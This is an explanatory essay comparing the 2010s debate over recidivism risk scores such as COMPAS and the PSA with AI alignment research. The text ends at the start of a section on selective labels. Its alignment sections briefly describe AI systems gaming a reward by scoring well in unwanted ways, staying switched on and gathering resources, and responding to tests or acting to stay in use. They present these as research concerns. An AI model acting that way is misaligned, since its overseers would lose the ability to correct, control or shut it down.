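# How the recidivism algorithm debate anticipated and diverged from later AI alignment concerns

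## Risk scores in court and the problem of AI alignment

A risk-assessment tool is a formula or program that uses facts about a person to score the chance of a future event. In American criminal justice that event is usually recidivism, or reoffending, which in practice means a new arrest, charge or conviction within a fixed period. Judges consult the scores when setting bail and sentencing. Parole boards use them to decide on release, and prison and probation staff use them to decide where to house people and how closely to supervise them. *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Stevenson and Cox, 2026) counts more than 1,000 counties that use such tools for bail and pretrial detention, and at least 27 states that use them in sentencing. During the 2010s journalists, lawyers and statisticians argued over whether the scores were accurate and fair,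 and whether a defendant could challenge them.

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what people intend, including in situations its makers did not test. Work on it developed separately from the debate over risk scores, among computer scientists and philosophers who were mostly thinking about machines far more capable than risk-scoring tools. In both subjects, people have to write down what they want in a form a computer can use, and the written version seldom matches what they want. It is less clear how much else the two have in common.

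### One defendant, and a hundred imaginary ones

In the spring of 2014 Brisha Borden, aged 18, and a friend picked up a child's bicycle and scooter in a Florida suburb, tried to ride them, and dropped them when a woman ran after them. A neighbour had already called the police, who arrested both. The charge was burglary and petty theft of goods worth $80. Borden's record consisted of four juvenile misdemeanours. When she arrived at the jail, a computer program gave her a score of 8, which meant high risk.

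*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, compared Borden with Vernon Prater, a 41-year-old whom police had picked up for shoplifting $86.35 worth of tools. Prater had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, and received a risk score of 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges and Prater was in prison for a warehouse burglary. The program was COMPAS, a commercial tool from Northpointe, which later renamed itself Equivant.

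A *feature* is any fact that goes into the score, such as age or the number of earlier arrests. The *outcome label* is the recorded event that developers train the tool to predict or test it against. For COMPAS, this is rearrest within two years, according to *Risk Assessment*, a plain-language guide from the criminal justice news site The Appeal. Rearrest is a *proxy* for crime, meaning a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing people care about. (Writers on fairness also use "proxy" for an input that carries information about a trait left out, as a home address can about race.) The *base rate* is the share of a group to whom the event happens. Somebody also has to choose the *threshold*, the score at which "low risk" becomes "high risk".

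Suppose a tool scores 100 people, and two years later a researcher checks who had a new arrest. The numbers here are invented.

| | Rearrested | Not rearrested | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 30 | 18 | 48 |
| Labelled low risk | 10 | 42 | 52 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The base rate is 40 percent. The 18 people in the top row who had no new arrest are *false positives*, and the 10 in the row below who did have one are *false negatives*. The false positive rate is the 18 divided by all 60 people who had no new arrest, or 30 percent. Dividing the 18 by all 48 people labelled high risk is just as reasonable and gives 37.5 percent. These fractions measure different things, and people who quote one as if it were the other misunderstand each other. Raising the threshold would move some of the 18 out of the top row, but probably also some of the 30 who were rearrested.

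Borden belongs with the 18 and Prater with the 10. The pairing is memorable but weak evidence, because any imperfect tool will produce such pairs, and a defender of COMPAS could have found pairs in the same files that the tool scored correctly. Judging the tool requires counts, which Angwin and colleagues went on to make for more than 7,000 people arrested in the same county.

### From parole tables to COMPAS and the PSA

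Scoring of this kind dates to 1928, when Ernest Burgess, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, studied the records of 3,000 men paroled from three Illinois prisons. *Parole Prediction* (Schuessler, 1955) describes the procedure. Burgess sorted the men by 21 items, such as type of offence, number of associates and nationality. A man earned one point for each item on which men in his category had violated parole less often than average, and his score was the total. Of the men with 16 or more points, 1.5 percent had violated parole, compared with 76 percent of those with four or fewer.

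Illinois brought the method into its prisons in 1933 and remained the only state with such an instrument until the 1960s. Burgess's items included "social types" such as the hobo and the ne'er-do-well, and a version by his assistant Clark Tibbitts openly counted being Black against a prisoner. Stevenson and Cox argue that the method came out of eugenic criminology, the theory that people with inborn defects commit most crime. They concede that this is rarely explicit in the early papers, and their evidence is circumstantial. It consists of vocabulary, the purpose of parole at the time, and memberships such as Burgess's in the American Eugenics Society. Their stronger point is that Burgess took nearly every item from around the time of sentencing and almost none from a man's conduct in prison, so the score could hardly measure whether he had reformed. They also observe that Burgess's successors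 debated weights and the number of items at length but hardly ever asked what the score was supposed to measure.

The tables also had practical problems. Michael Hakeem checked one that Illinois had built in 1938 against 1,108 men paroled in the next two years, and found that at every score they violated parole less often than the table predicted. Lloyd Ohlin got the same result with 8,013 parolees. Conditions had changed since the table was built, a problem that machine-learning researchers now call distribution shift. Ohlin's remedy was to correct the table every year with the latest parole results. Even new tables did not help much. Ohlin and Otis Dudley Duncan calculated that 22 published tables reduced prediction errors by an average of only 16 percent, compared with making the same guess for everybody.

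The federal government took up the idea in the 1970s because officials were deciding like cases differently, a reason that recurs throughout this history. The US Board of Parole wanted to "structure discretion and equalize decision making", in the words of the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *A Comparison of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines Criminal History Category*. Its instrument was the Salient Factor Score, which Hoffman and Beck built from the records of 902 released prisoners and tested on 1,581 more (*Parole Decision-Making*, 1974). They began with 66 variables and kept nine, among them prior convictions, drug history and recent employment. Some of the rejected variables did predict the outcome. Hoffman and Beck dropped earlier arrests that had not led to a conviction because they thought it wrong to hold those against an individual.

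Hoffman and Beck deliberately kept Burgess's simple addition because earlier comparisons had found that more sophisticated statistical methods fitted the original cases better but lost more of their accuracy on new ones. In the test group, 91 percent of the people in the best risk category went two years without a serious new sentence, a return to prison or an outstanding warrant for absconding, as did 55 percent of those in the worst category. Most of the people rated "poor" risks therefore succeeded, so "high risk" should not be read as "will reoffend". Hoffman and Beck compared the score to a forecast of a 60 percent chance of rain, which helps people decide whether to take an umbrella but can't tell them whether it will rain that day.

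The board used the score together with offence severity, in a grid that crossed four risk categories with six grades of severity. Each cell gave a customary range of time to serve. Examiners could depart from the range if they gave written reasons and another examiner agreed. In a later history of federal parole, Hoffman writes that the success of these guidelines played a substantial part in the decision to create sentencing guidelines for the federal courts, which took effect in 1987. Hoffman helped build the system and so is not a neutral judge, but the sequence of events fits this account.

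Specialists usually sort the tools into generations. *Risk Assessment Instruments Validated and Implemented in Correctional Settings* (Desmarais and Singh, 2013) describes the first generation as an expert's unaided judgement. The second scores mostly fixed facts such as age and criminal record, and includes the Salient Factor Score. Third-generation tools such as the Level of Service Inventory-Revised add things that can change, like attitudes and drug use, so that staff can see what to treat. The fourth generation, which includes COMPAS, ties the score to a plan for managing the case. The numbering is a little misleading as history, since Burgess was adding up points decades before the "second" generation arrived. But it does highlight COMPAS's connection to case management, which is often overlooked. The Appeal notes that corrections departments first used COMPAS as software for managing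 cases, and that its use in sentencing came later.

Atkinson and Casagrande (2026), in *Efficiency vs. Equity*, add a fifth generation of tools that use machine learning, in which a program calculates from past cases how much weight to give each feature. They classify logistic regression, a standard statistical method, as machine learning, so the fifth generation differs less from earlier tools than the label suggests. They also report that no criminal risk tool in use relies on a large language model or a deep neural network, the technologies that today's alignment research mainly studies.

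The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the other tool that matters for the later debate, came out of a campaign against cash bail. Under cash bail, defendants who cannot pay stay in jail until trial. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, a philanthropic body, reported in *Developing a National Model for Pre-Trial Risk Assessment* (2013) that more than 60 percent of the people in American jails were awaiting trial and that judges made most release decisions "in a subjective manner". The foundation's researchers collected 1.5 million cases from nearly 300 jurisdictions. About half were usable, according to APPR, the initiative that now supports courts in using the tool; in the rest, the defendant had stayed in detention or the data had gaps. The researchers chose nine factors from the usable cases, and the PSA turns these into scores for missing a court date, for a new arrest and for a new violent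 arrest. It needs no interview, and in that respect it is closer to the parole score of 1973 than to COMPAS.

Reformers therefore wanted risk tools to make officials more consistent and reduce the number of poor people in jail. These aims are compatible, but judges can use the scores to justify detaining some defendants as well as releasing others without bail. Stevenson and Cox focus on detention, while the sponsors of the PSA understandably talked about release.

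### What alignment means

In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, wrote that if people use a machine whose operation they cannot effectively interfere with, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really ...". *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) treats this as an early version of the alignment problem. The parole examiners of the 1970s may have used a score with the wrong purpose, but unlike the people in Wiener's warning, they could overrule it.

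The stock illustration of the alignment problem is King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that, so his food turned to gold too. In a modern version, designers give a learning system a number to maximise, called a reward, and the system tries out behaviour and keeps whatever raises the number. Anything the designers forgot to include in the reward has no effect on which behaviour the system keeps. A more capable system searches better, so it is more likely to find ways of scoring well that nobody wanted.

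The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2014 that greater intelligence would not by itself give a system better goals, because any level of intelligence can go with any goal. He called this the orthogonality thesis. If he is right, nobody should count on enough reasoning ability to bring moral insight, as some moral philosophers, including Derek Parfit and Peter Singer, have hoped. Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell also argued that, whatever a system's final goal, it will usually achieve more of it by staying switched on and acquiring resources. This claim is known as instrumental convergence. Russell proposes building machines that remain uncertain about their objective, which gives them a reason to defer to people and allow themselves to be shut down.

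Alignment also requires deciding what a system should be aligned *with*. Gabriel and Ghazavi consider instructions, intentions and preferences, and point out that a person can be misinformed or unethical in all three. They also criticize technical work for mostly imagining one person and one machine, when many systems affect whole populations whose members disagree. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed in 2004 that a machine should aim at what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. His proposal leaves open whether their wishes would converge.

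For decades, most discussion of AI alignment was about hypothetical machines. The subject became practical once researchers began training systems on human judgements of their behaviour, a method called reward modelling. Developers now use versions of this method on chatbots and on software agents that carry out long tasks, and alignment concerns those products as well as the superhuman systems that may follow them.

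Whether a biased risk score counts as an alignment failure depends on how broadly "alignment" is defined. Gabriel and Ghazavi would count it as one, since they list racially skewed criminal justice tools as cases of "social value misalignment", in which technology fails to do what a society wants of it. On a narrower usage, alignment is a problem only for systems that pursue goals, and COMPAS does not. It produces a number from the facts it is given, and a judge then acts. Both usages are defensible, but much of the apparent continuity between the recidivism and alignment debates comes from switching between them.

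### The middle of 2016

Important events in both debates took place within about two months of each other in 2016. On 23 May, ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, reporting that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants at almost twice the rate of white defendants, which Northpointe disputed. In June, Dario Amodei and other AI researchers at Google, OpenAI and elsewhere released *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which listed ways ordinary machine-learning systems might cause accidents. In July, the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided *State v. Loomis*, upholding a prison sentence imposed by a judge who had seen a COMPAS score whose calculation the defendant could not examine.

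The three had different readers and concerned different machines, though they can look like a single moment of public reckoning with algorithms. The journalists and the court were dealing with a questionnaire and a formula already in daily use, while the AI researchers had in mind systems that learn by acting.

Risk tools and trained AI systems are easier to compare piece by piece. A risk tool has features that somebody chose, an outcome label, a test of accuracy, a pattern of errors, and an official who acts on the result. Most of these have some counterpart in a trained AI system. For each piece, one can ask what the critics of risk scores saw, whether the same problem reappeared in alignment research, and what was new when it did. The outdated Illinois parole table is a simple example. Hakeem and Ohlin saw that a rule fitted to one set of people can fail on the next, and alignment researchers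 worry that a system will fail in conditions absent from its training. However, a parole table could not respond to being tested or take steps to stay in use, as an AI system might.

None of this shows whether one field influenced the other. Two groups can run into the same problem independently, particularly when both fit models to records of the past, so a claim of influence needs separate evidence, such as a citation or a researcher who worked in both fields.

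## How a risk score was built from chosen factors

People chose and named every feature in the PSA and COMPAS, so defendants and critics could argue about the features one at a time, even when they could not see the whole calculation. The two tools differ mainly in how much of the calculation an outsider can reproduce.

### The PSA: seven factors, thirteen points

The PSA's "new criminal activity" score, one of three, uses seven of the nine factors. APPR now calls it the "new criminal arrest" score. The points below come from the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016).

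| What the defendant's record shows | Points added |
|---|---|
| Under 23 when arrested | 2 |
| An earlier charge still pending | 3 |
| Any past misdemeanour conviction | 1 |
| Any past felony conviction | 1 |
| Past convictions for violence | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more |
| Missed pretrial court dates in the past two years | 1 for a single one, 2 for several |
| Any past sentence to jail or prison | 2 |

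The highest possible total is 13. A 22-year-old with one misdemeanour conviction who is arrested while an earlier charge is pending gets 2 points for age, 3 for the pending charge and 1 for the conviction, for a total of 6. The same person at 23 gets 4. Anyone with the table can calculate the score, including a defence lawyer who suspects that a clerk has entered something wrongly.

Court staff then convert the total to a score from 1 to 6. According to a fact sheet from Stanford Law School (2019), the rates of new crime for these scores were 10, 15, 23, 30, 48 and 55 percent in the data used to build the tool. The rate rises by five percentage points from 1 to 2 but by eighteen from 4 to 5, and a judge who sees only the score cannot know this.

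The developers, Marie VanNostrand and Christopher Lowenkamp, had hundreds of facts about each defendant to choose from, including drug use, mental health, family situation and employment. They kept the nine that best predicted the three outcomes across jurisdictions. Lowenkamp said he set the weights by rounding the odds ratios from a logistic regression, to make scoring easier and to help the tool work in new places.

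Logistic regression estimates how much each factor multiplies the odds of an outcome when the other factors stay the same. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 20 percent chance means odds of 1 to 4. A factor with an odds ratio of 2 would double those odds to 2 to 4, a chance of 33 percent. The published points only roughly approximate the fitted model because they are added together, whereas odds ratios are multiplied. Hoffman and Beck had made much the same trade-off in 1974, when they kept simple addition for the federal parole score.

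### COMPAS: from questionnaire to decile

Northpointe first developed COMPAS in 1998, and some agencies still use it, including the New Mexico jail studied in *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*. The full questionnaire has 137 items. Staff copy some answers, such as the number of earlier arrests, from official records and ask the defendant other questions. Northpointe's *Measurement & Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009) lists questions about how many of the person's friends have ever been arrested, whether there are gangs in the neighbourhood, and how often the person gets bored. For one item, the interviewer judges whether the person is a suspected gang member.

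The software combines answers on a single topic into a *subscale*. Three subscales go into the score for violent reoffending. They cover history of violence, history of noncompliance (such as new arrests while on probation), and problems with work and education. The *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), which Northpointe wrote for the officials who use the tool, sets out how they fit together:

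violence score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × work and education problems + w₅ × history of noncompliance

The guide uses the same symbol, "w", for every weight. The subscripts here show that the weights may differ. Northpointe says the size of each weight depends on how strongly the item was associated with new offences against people in its study data, but it does not give the values. The minus signs mean the score falls as people get older and is lower for those who were first arrested at a later age.

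The result is a raw score that means little by itself. The software compares it with the scores of a *norm group*, a reference population, and reports which *decile*, or tenth, of that group it falls into. Northpointe's composite norm group had 7,381 people from prisons, jails and probation, whose raw violence scores ran from −4.06 to 1.85. A raw score of −1.1 falls in decile 8, which Northpointe calls high, while a score of −1.3 falls in decile 7, which it calls medium.

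A decile of 8 means that a person scored higher than about 70 percent of a reference group, called the norm group. It is not a probability of rearrest. Roughly three in ten members of the norm group count as high risk regardless of how many go on to offend, and the guide warns that a low decile may not mean low risk if the norm group is very violent. Each agency picks whichever of the eight norm groups it thinks is most like its own population, so the same answers can produce different deciles in two counties.

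The guide uses an imaginary case to explain results that surprise probation officers. A man has five past arrests, for assault, domestic violence, a violent property offence and a weapons offence, which put him in the top decile for history of violence. But he is 51 and was first arrested at 33, so his violence risk score falls in decile 3. If he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16, it would fall in decile 8.

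Criminologists chose the questions in COMPAS, how to group them and which subscales counted, while statistics supplied only the weights. This is not machine learning as most people now use the term. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) describes COMPAS as a product of years of sociological study, and adds that people easily forget this because the tool has been at the centre of arguments about machine learning. Criminal Legal News, for example, reported that COMPAS "uses 137 data points" just after quoting a researcher on the public's faith in "big data" and "machine learning". When Rudin and colleagues tried to reconstruct the score and found that age did not seem to enter it as the published equation implied, Northpointe's staff replied that the equation was informal. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model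 Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, understood this reply to mean that COMPAS is logistic regression on a few transformed variables. It would still count as machine learning under the broad usage of Atkinson and Casagrande, which includes logistic regression.

The figure of 137 overstates how many items go into the risk score. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* objected that the risk assessment has "six inputs only", and that most of the 137 items measure needs, such as treatment, and are not used to predict risk. But six is too low, because it counts a subscale of a dozen questions as one input. The best count comes from Rudin and colleagues, who found that the violence score uses up to 26 of the items.

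### Who chooses what

Prediction tools divide the work between people and computers in four ways. The four kinds of tool are easy to confuse because writers call them all "algorithms".

| Stage | What people decide | What the computer works out | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen factors with set points | The factors and the rule for points | Nothing beyond addition | Burgess's parole table |
| Chosen factors with fitted weights | The factors | How much each one counts | COMPAS |
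| Chosen inputs with learned interactions | A list of inputs | Which inputs matter, for whom, and at what cut-offs | Random forests |
| Learned features | The raw data and the outcome label | The features themselves | Language models |

The PSA falls between the top two rows. Its weights come from a regression and were then rounded to fixed points that a clerk can add up. *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction* (2015) describes another such score, which researchers made for the New York police by rounding logistic regression coefficients.

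In a tool that adds up points, a factor counts the same for everybody. A pending charge is worth 3 points on the PSA whether the defendant is 19 or 60. *Random forests* drop this restriction. The criminologist Richard Berk, at the University of Pennsylvania, pioneered their use in criminal justice, and Philadelphia's probation department began using one in 2009 to decide how closely to supervise people. Barnes and Hyatt built three successive versions with Berk, whom they call the project's driving force, and describe them in *Classifying Adult Probationers by Forecasting Future Offending* (2012).

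The third version has 12 inputs, among them age, earlier jail stays, ZIP code and years since the last serious offence. It sorts people by the offences it forecasts for the next two years. "High risk" means a serious crime such as murder, robbery or aggravated assault, "moderate" means only lesser offences, and "low" means none.

A random forest is a large collection of decision trees, each a branching sequence of simple questions. To build a tree, the program starts with past cases and picks three of the 12 inputs at random. It splits the cases using the input and cut-off that best separate the outcomes. It then splits each resulting group the same way, with a new random draw of inputs, until all the cases in a group have the same outcome or the group can't be divided further. The Philadelphia model has 500 trees with 8.74 million nodes, the points where a tree splits or ends. Each tree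 assigns a new probationer a risk level, and the model uses the level assigned by the most trees, or the higher level if there is a tie.

Barnes and Hyatt trace one path down tree number 404. The first split separates people whose first adult charge for violence came before about age 26 from everyone else, including those never charged with violence as adults. The path follows the second group. Further splits narrow it to people whose juvenile offending began by age 17.6 and who were no older than 20.8 when probation started. None of them was old enough to have had a first adult violence charge after 26, so the group contains only people with no such charge. At this point, 253 of the original 119,988 cases remain. Of these, 89 had ended in a serious offence, 98 in a lesser one and 66 in none.

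The tree then splits the group by ZIP code, juvenile age again, ZIP code again, years since the last serious offence, and days in jail. The last split is by whether the person is younger than 19.43. The tree votes "moderate" for those who are and "high" for those who are not, based on three past cases on each side. A criminologist would be unlikely to write that rule, because it runs against the usual finding that younger people are riskier. Barnes and Hyatt respond that this tree casts only one of 500 votes, and that the other trees can make up for its errors.

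People still made many of the decisions. The department concluded that it could handle about 15 percent of its caseload as high risk, so the researchers tuned the model to put about that share in the high-risk category. The department's leaders treated missing a serious offender as roughly 2.6 times as bad as supervising someone closely unnecessarily. They also had the researchers add three weak inputs, on juvenile offending, sexual offences and the seriousness of the current case, because they thought they could not politically defend a tool without them. *Predicting Recidivism Risk* (Ritter, 2013) presents this flexibility as an advantage, because officials can add variables they care about and the forest will make little use of those that don't help. The final model put people in the correct category, out of three, 66 percent of the time.

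The forest is hard for a critic to assess because its list of inputs, though as readable as the PSA's, doesn't show what each factor does. A person could read any one of the 8.74 million nodes, but being 19 can raise the forecast on one branch and lower it on another. Barnes and Hyatt had to measure each input's importance indirectly, by replacing its values with random numbers and seeing how much accuracy the model lost. When they scrambled current age, the high-risk forecasts lost more than 11 percent of their accuracy.

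The developers of a language model supply text, and training forms patterns in the model that nobody has named. Because these features are learned, there is no list of inputs to read. Atkinson and Casagrande report that no criminal risk tool in use works this way, so the arguments about risk scores in the 2010s all concerned tools whose inputs people had picked.

### Arguing about one factor at a time

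The choice to exclude a factor is easy to write into a rule, and easy to check, when each factor is listed separately. For example, New York did not allow pretrial tools to use age, gender or marital status, according to a footnote in the COMPAS guide. Jessica Eaglin, a legal scholar, argues in *Constructing Recidivism Risk* that developers make many such choices with no law to guide them, and that the choices involve judgements about equality and the purpose of punishment as well as accuracy. The clearest disputes were over work, arrests and age.

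COMPAS includes a question about how hard it is for people to find a job above the minimum wage compared with others. Rudin and colleagues call such questions direct proxies for socioeconomic status, and doubt whether anyone should collect the answers to score risk. The objection is that a poor defendant gets a higher score than a rich one with the same record. Northpointe replied that work and education problems predict trouble. In a sample of 6,485 California prisoners close to release, each extra decile on the subscale for these problems was associated with an 11 percent higher rate of return to prison for a technical violation, a stronger link than for any other needs scale. Northpointe also argued that including employment allows a score to reflect improvement, which a score based only on past events can't do.

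The first reply is weaker than it looks, since a technical violation means breaking a rule of parole and need not involve any crime, let alone a violent one. The PSA's developers also found that adding items that require an interview did not improve prediction for any of the three outcomes. That doesn't settle the matter for COMPAS, which predicts over two years and not just to the end of a trial, but it does put the burden of proof on those who want to ask the questions. Northpointe's second reply is a good reason for a probation officer to know whether somebody has a job, but a much poorer reason for a judge to count unemployment towards a sentence.

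Questions about friends and attitudes raised a separate, constitutional objection. Karp (2023) argues that the First Amendment, which protects speech and association, makes abstract beliefs inadmissible at sentencing, and that the factors in general risk tools lack the necessary connection to the defendant's own offence. Critics need an accurate list of inputs to tell whether this argument applies to the COMPAS risk scores, but Northpointe's 2009 document is inconsistent. It names "criminal associates" among the main factors behind the score for general reoffending, but leaves the subscale about friends out of the list of what goes into it.

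The dispute over arrests concerns race. If police arrest people of one race more readily for the same conduct, those people will have longer records and higher scores. COMPAS counts earlier arrests, and the Philadelphia forest counts charges. The PSA relies mostly on convictions, but its score for new criminal activity gives the largest weight, 3 points, to a pending charge. Hoffman and Beck had left out arrests without convictions on principle. Barnes and Hyatt report that using charges was a difficult decision in Philadelphia because the department answers to judges. They defend it by arguing that plea bargains and trials strip out information, so charges reveal more about a person's past than convictions do. That may be statistically right, but counting charges means that an accusation can raise a person's score even after an acquittal. The psychologist Sarah Desmarais argued for convictions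 in response to Rudin and colleagues, who agreed that convictions are the better measure.

The PSA's sponsors defended their factors as "neutral information". They also reported that defendants with the same score failed at similar rates regardless of race. This counts in the tool's favour, but it can't show whether police made the arrests even-handedly, because a "failure" is usually a new arrest.

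### Youth as an excuse and as a risk

Age is an accepted predictor of reoffending. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth* (Stevenson and Slobogin, 2018) measured how much of the variation in the COMPAS violence scores of 4,020 defendants in Broward County, Florida, each factor could explain. Age alone explained 57 percent, while all the study's measures of criminal history together explained about 20 percent. On average, 18-year-olds scored twice as high as 40-year-olds.

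These percentages are not the secret weights. Stevenson and Slobogin had no data on employment, for example, and since young people are more often out of work, some of the apparent effect of age may come from the job questions. They say this makes little practical difference, because young people get much higher scores either way. The figure for the general reoffending score was lower, at 27 percent, but age probably still accounts for some of the gap between Brisha Borden, who was 18 and scored 8, and Vernon Prater, who was 41 and scored 3.

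Youth can raise a risk score, but American law usually treats it as a reason for leniency. The Supreme Court has barred the death penalty and mandatory life without parole for juvenile offenders, partly because they are less to blame. A judge may reasonably consider a young defendant both less blameworthy and more dangerous, but to weigh the two, the judge needs to know that youth is behind the score. Stevenson and Slobogin imagine James, 18, who faces a marijuana charge with another pending, and Carl, 40, who is charged with aggravated assault and has a conviction for armed robbery. They think it very possible that COMPAS would give both the same violence score. A judge who reads "high risk" as a comment on character will then treat James's youth as making him more blameworthy as well as more dangerous.

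Northpointe openly acknowledged the importance of age. In its guide, it describes age as one of the best predictors of violent reoffending, says that age carries a lot of weight, and compares the score to car insurance, where drivers under 25 can count as high risk without having had an accident. It also advises officials to look closely at cases where the score and the violent record disagree, and to consider overriding the score. This is a sound defence of the prediction, but the insurance comparison fails at sentencing because judges, unlike insurers, have to decide how much blame a person deserves.

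Stevenson and Slobogin want judges to see the two or three factors that contributed most to each defendant's score, but they do not want age removed. They argue that publishing the formula is not enough. Virginia's worksheets are public, yet only 29 percent of Virginia judges in a survey called themselves "very familiar" with their risk tool. On the worksheet for fraud and larceny, an 18-year-old gets 21 points more than a similar 50-year-old, while three or more adult felony convictions add 15.

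### Why deleting race is not enough

Unlike Clark Tibbitts's old parole table, the PSA and the published COMPAS equation leave out race. But omitting race does not remove its influence from the score, as a small example with invented numbers shows. Suppose developers have records on 100 people from each of two racial groups, and know only whether each person had a prior arrest and whether a new arrest followed.

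| | Prior arrest | No prior arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60 people, 24 rearrested | 40 people, 12 rearrested |
| Group B | 30 people, 9 rearrested | 70 people, 14 rearrested |

Within each group, people with a prior arrest have a rearrest rate 10 percentage points higher than people without one: 40 percent against 30 in group A, and 30 against 20 in group B. Suppose the developers remove group membership from their data. Across both groups, 33 of the 90 people with a prior arrest were rearrested, or 36.7 percent, compared with 26 of the 110 without one, or 23.6 percent. The apparent effect of a prior arrest has grown from 10 points to 13. The extra 3 points come from a difference between the groups, which now appears as an effect of prior arrests because people with a prior arrest are more likely to belong to group A.

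A tool that used race would predict an average of 36 percent for group A and 23 percent for group B. A tool without race as an input predicts averages of 31.5 and 27.5 percent. Removing race narrows the gap but does not close it, and a member of group B with a prior arrest now gets a prediction of 36.7 percent when the true rate for such people is 30 percent. If the developers add more inputs that differ between the groups, the average predictions will tend to move back towards 36 and 23 percent.

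ZIP code is an obvious input of that kind. The earlier Philadelphia models used census figures for each area, such as average income and house value. For the third version, the researchers switched to the ZIP code itself "to represent everything about each of these geographic areas". In a segregated city, that includes race. The PSA's developers avoided geography altogether, so race can't affect the score through location, but it still can through criminal record.

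Measuring the effect in a real tool requires data. Stevenson and Slobogin found that race and gender together explained about 10 percent of the variation in COMPAS violence scores, although neither appears in the published equation. Rudin and colleagues concluded that COMPAS seems to depend less strongly on proxies for race than on age. Both analyses lacked many of the questionnaire answers, so they can't rule out a larger effect through particular questions, but they suggest that race matters much less than age to the violence score.

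Removing the influence of race entirely would mean dropping or adjusting every input that differs between racial groups, including criminal record, which makes up most of the PSA's inputs. Because the inputs are listed, developers and courts can at least decide on each one separately. They can't do this when a system uses raw data to infer a trait that nobody entered.

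## Arrests in place of crime, and stated objectives in place of intentions

Even developers who agree about every input to a risk tool have to choose what it should predict. Nobody has a record of everyone who commits a crime, so developers use arrests. A tool trained on arrests estimates a person's chance of rearrest, which is roughly the chance that they commit an offence multiplied by the chance that police then arrest them for it. This is only approximate because police also arrest innocent people. The chance of arrest after an offence varies with the offence, the city and the offender, so the tool can rank people incorrectly by their risk of offending. If that chance were the same for everyone, the tool would underestimate everyone's risk by the same proportion and still rank them correctly.

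### Who gets arrested for violence

Police have wide discretion over where to look for drugs and which cars to stop, and there is ample evidence that members of racial minorities are more likely to be arrested for such offences. Researchers who wanted a fairer test of risk tools therefore used arrests for violence, where officers have less discretion. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined whether these arrests are a reliable measure of violent offending.

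The data cover about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. Each incident involved one victim and one offender, and police recorded each person as Black or white. The table gives the percentage of incidents that ended in an arrest.

| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Simple assault | 57 | 43 |
| Aggravated assault | 62 | 44 |
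| Robbery | 36 | 19 |
| Rape | 27 | 25 |
| Murder | 73 | 67 |
| All five | 56 | 42 |

Police arrested white offenders at higher rates than Black offenders for every offence, and by a wide margin for robbery and assault. Much of the gap comes from where people live. Police made arrests in 26 percent of simple assaults in Memphis, where 89 percent of the offenders were Black, and in 54 percent in and around Nashville, where 57 percent were Black. Within each city, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51 percent of Tennessee's incidents with Black offenders and only 5 percent of those with white offenders, so the statewide arrest rate was 20 percentage points higher for white offenders.

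Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations but can't distinguish between them with their data. Police may put less effort into the less serious violent crimes when the victims are Black, or residents who distrust the police, often because of past mistreatment, may be less willing to help them find a suspect. When the researchers controlled for the circumstances of each incident, the effect of the offender's race on assault arrests shrank almost to nothing, and its sign depended on which incidents they gave most weight. They conclude that no single figure for the effect of race is reliable. Their data also cover only the incidents that police knew about. A national survey of victims suggests that police knew about roughly two in five violent victimisations in 2019.

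Suppose one person in Memphis and one in Nashville each have a 30 percent chance of committing a simple assault that comes to police attention. At the two cities' arrest rates, the Memphis resident has about an 8 percent chance of a new arrest and the Nashville resident about 16 percent. A tool that fits the arrest records perfectly will rate the Nashville resident as twice the risk. It will also underrate people who are likely to commit rape, because rape leads to an arrest much less often than aggravated assault does.

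The claim that arrest records exaggerate offending by Black people is therefore well supported for drug and traffic offences, but probably weakly supported for robberies and assaults known to the police. Scores for general reoffending combine both kinds of offence because they count nearly any arrest. These findings do not justify raising Black defendants' violence scores. The gap is associated more with cities than with individuals, and the FBI data do not link incidents involving the same offender, which would be necessary to correct a two-year rearrest rate. Many tools also use prior arrests as an input, so the error can affect both the input and the outcome they predict.

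*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* shows that when a tool is trained to predict a proxy, adding an input can improve its predictions of the proxy while worsening its predictions of the thing the proxy stands for. For example, telling the tool which Tennessee city each person lives in would help it predict arrests, but would move its estimates further from the truth that both people are equally likely to commit an assault. The PSA's developers left out geography, which may have made the tool less accurate about arrests but more accurate about crime.

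The label also depends on how long defendants are followed. In *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms*, Han, Greenewald and Shah (2025) reanalysed ProPublica's records of roughly 10,000 Broward County defendants. Some had gone back into custody for breaking probation rules before any new arrest, and a yes-or-no label can count such people as successes. After allowing for this, Han and colleagues found no early racial difference in rearrest among people in the same COMPAS risk category, but a difference became detectable after about nine months among those rated low risk. Studies with six-month and two-year windows could therefore reach different conclusions about whether the same scores were fair. Han and colleagues suggest that housing, employment and social support may explain the late difference. Uneven policing could produce the same pattern, and arrest data alone isn't enough to distinguish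 between these explanations.

### Outcomes that judges prevent

A defendant who is in jail awaiting trial can't skip a court date or burgle a house. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) points out that the outcomes researchers can observe therefore depend on judges' earlier decisions. This is one reason the PSA's developers had to set aside so many of their cases.

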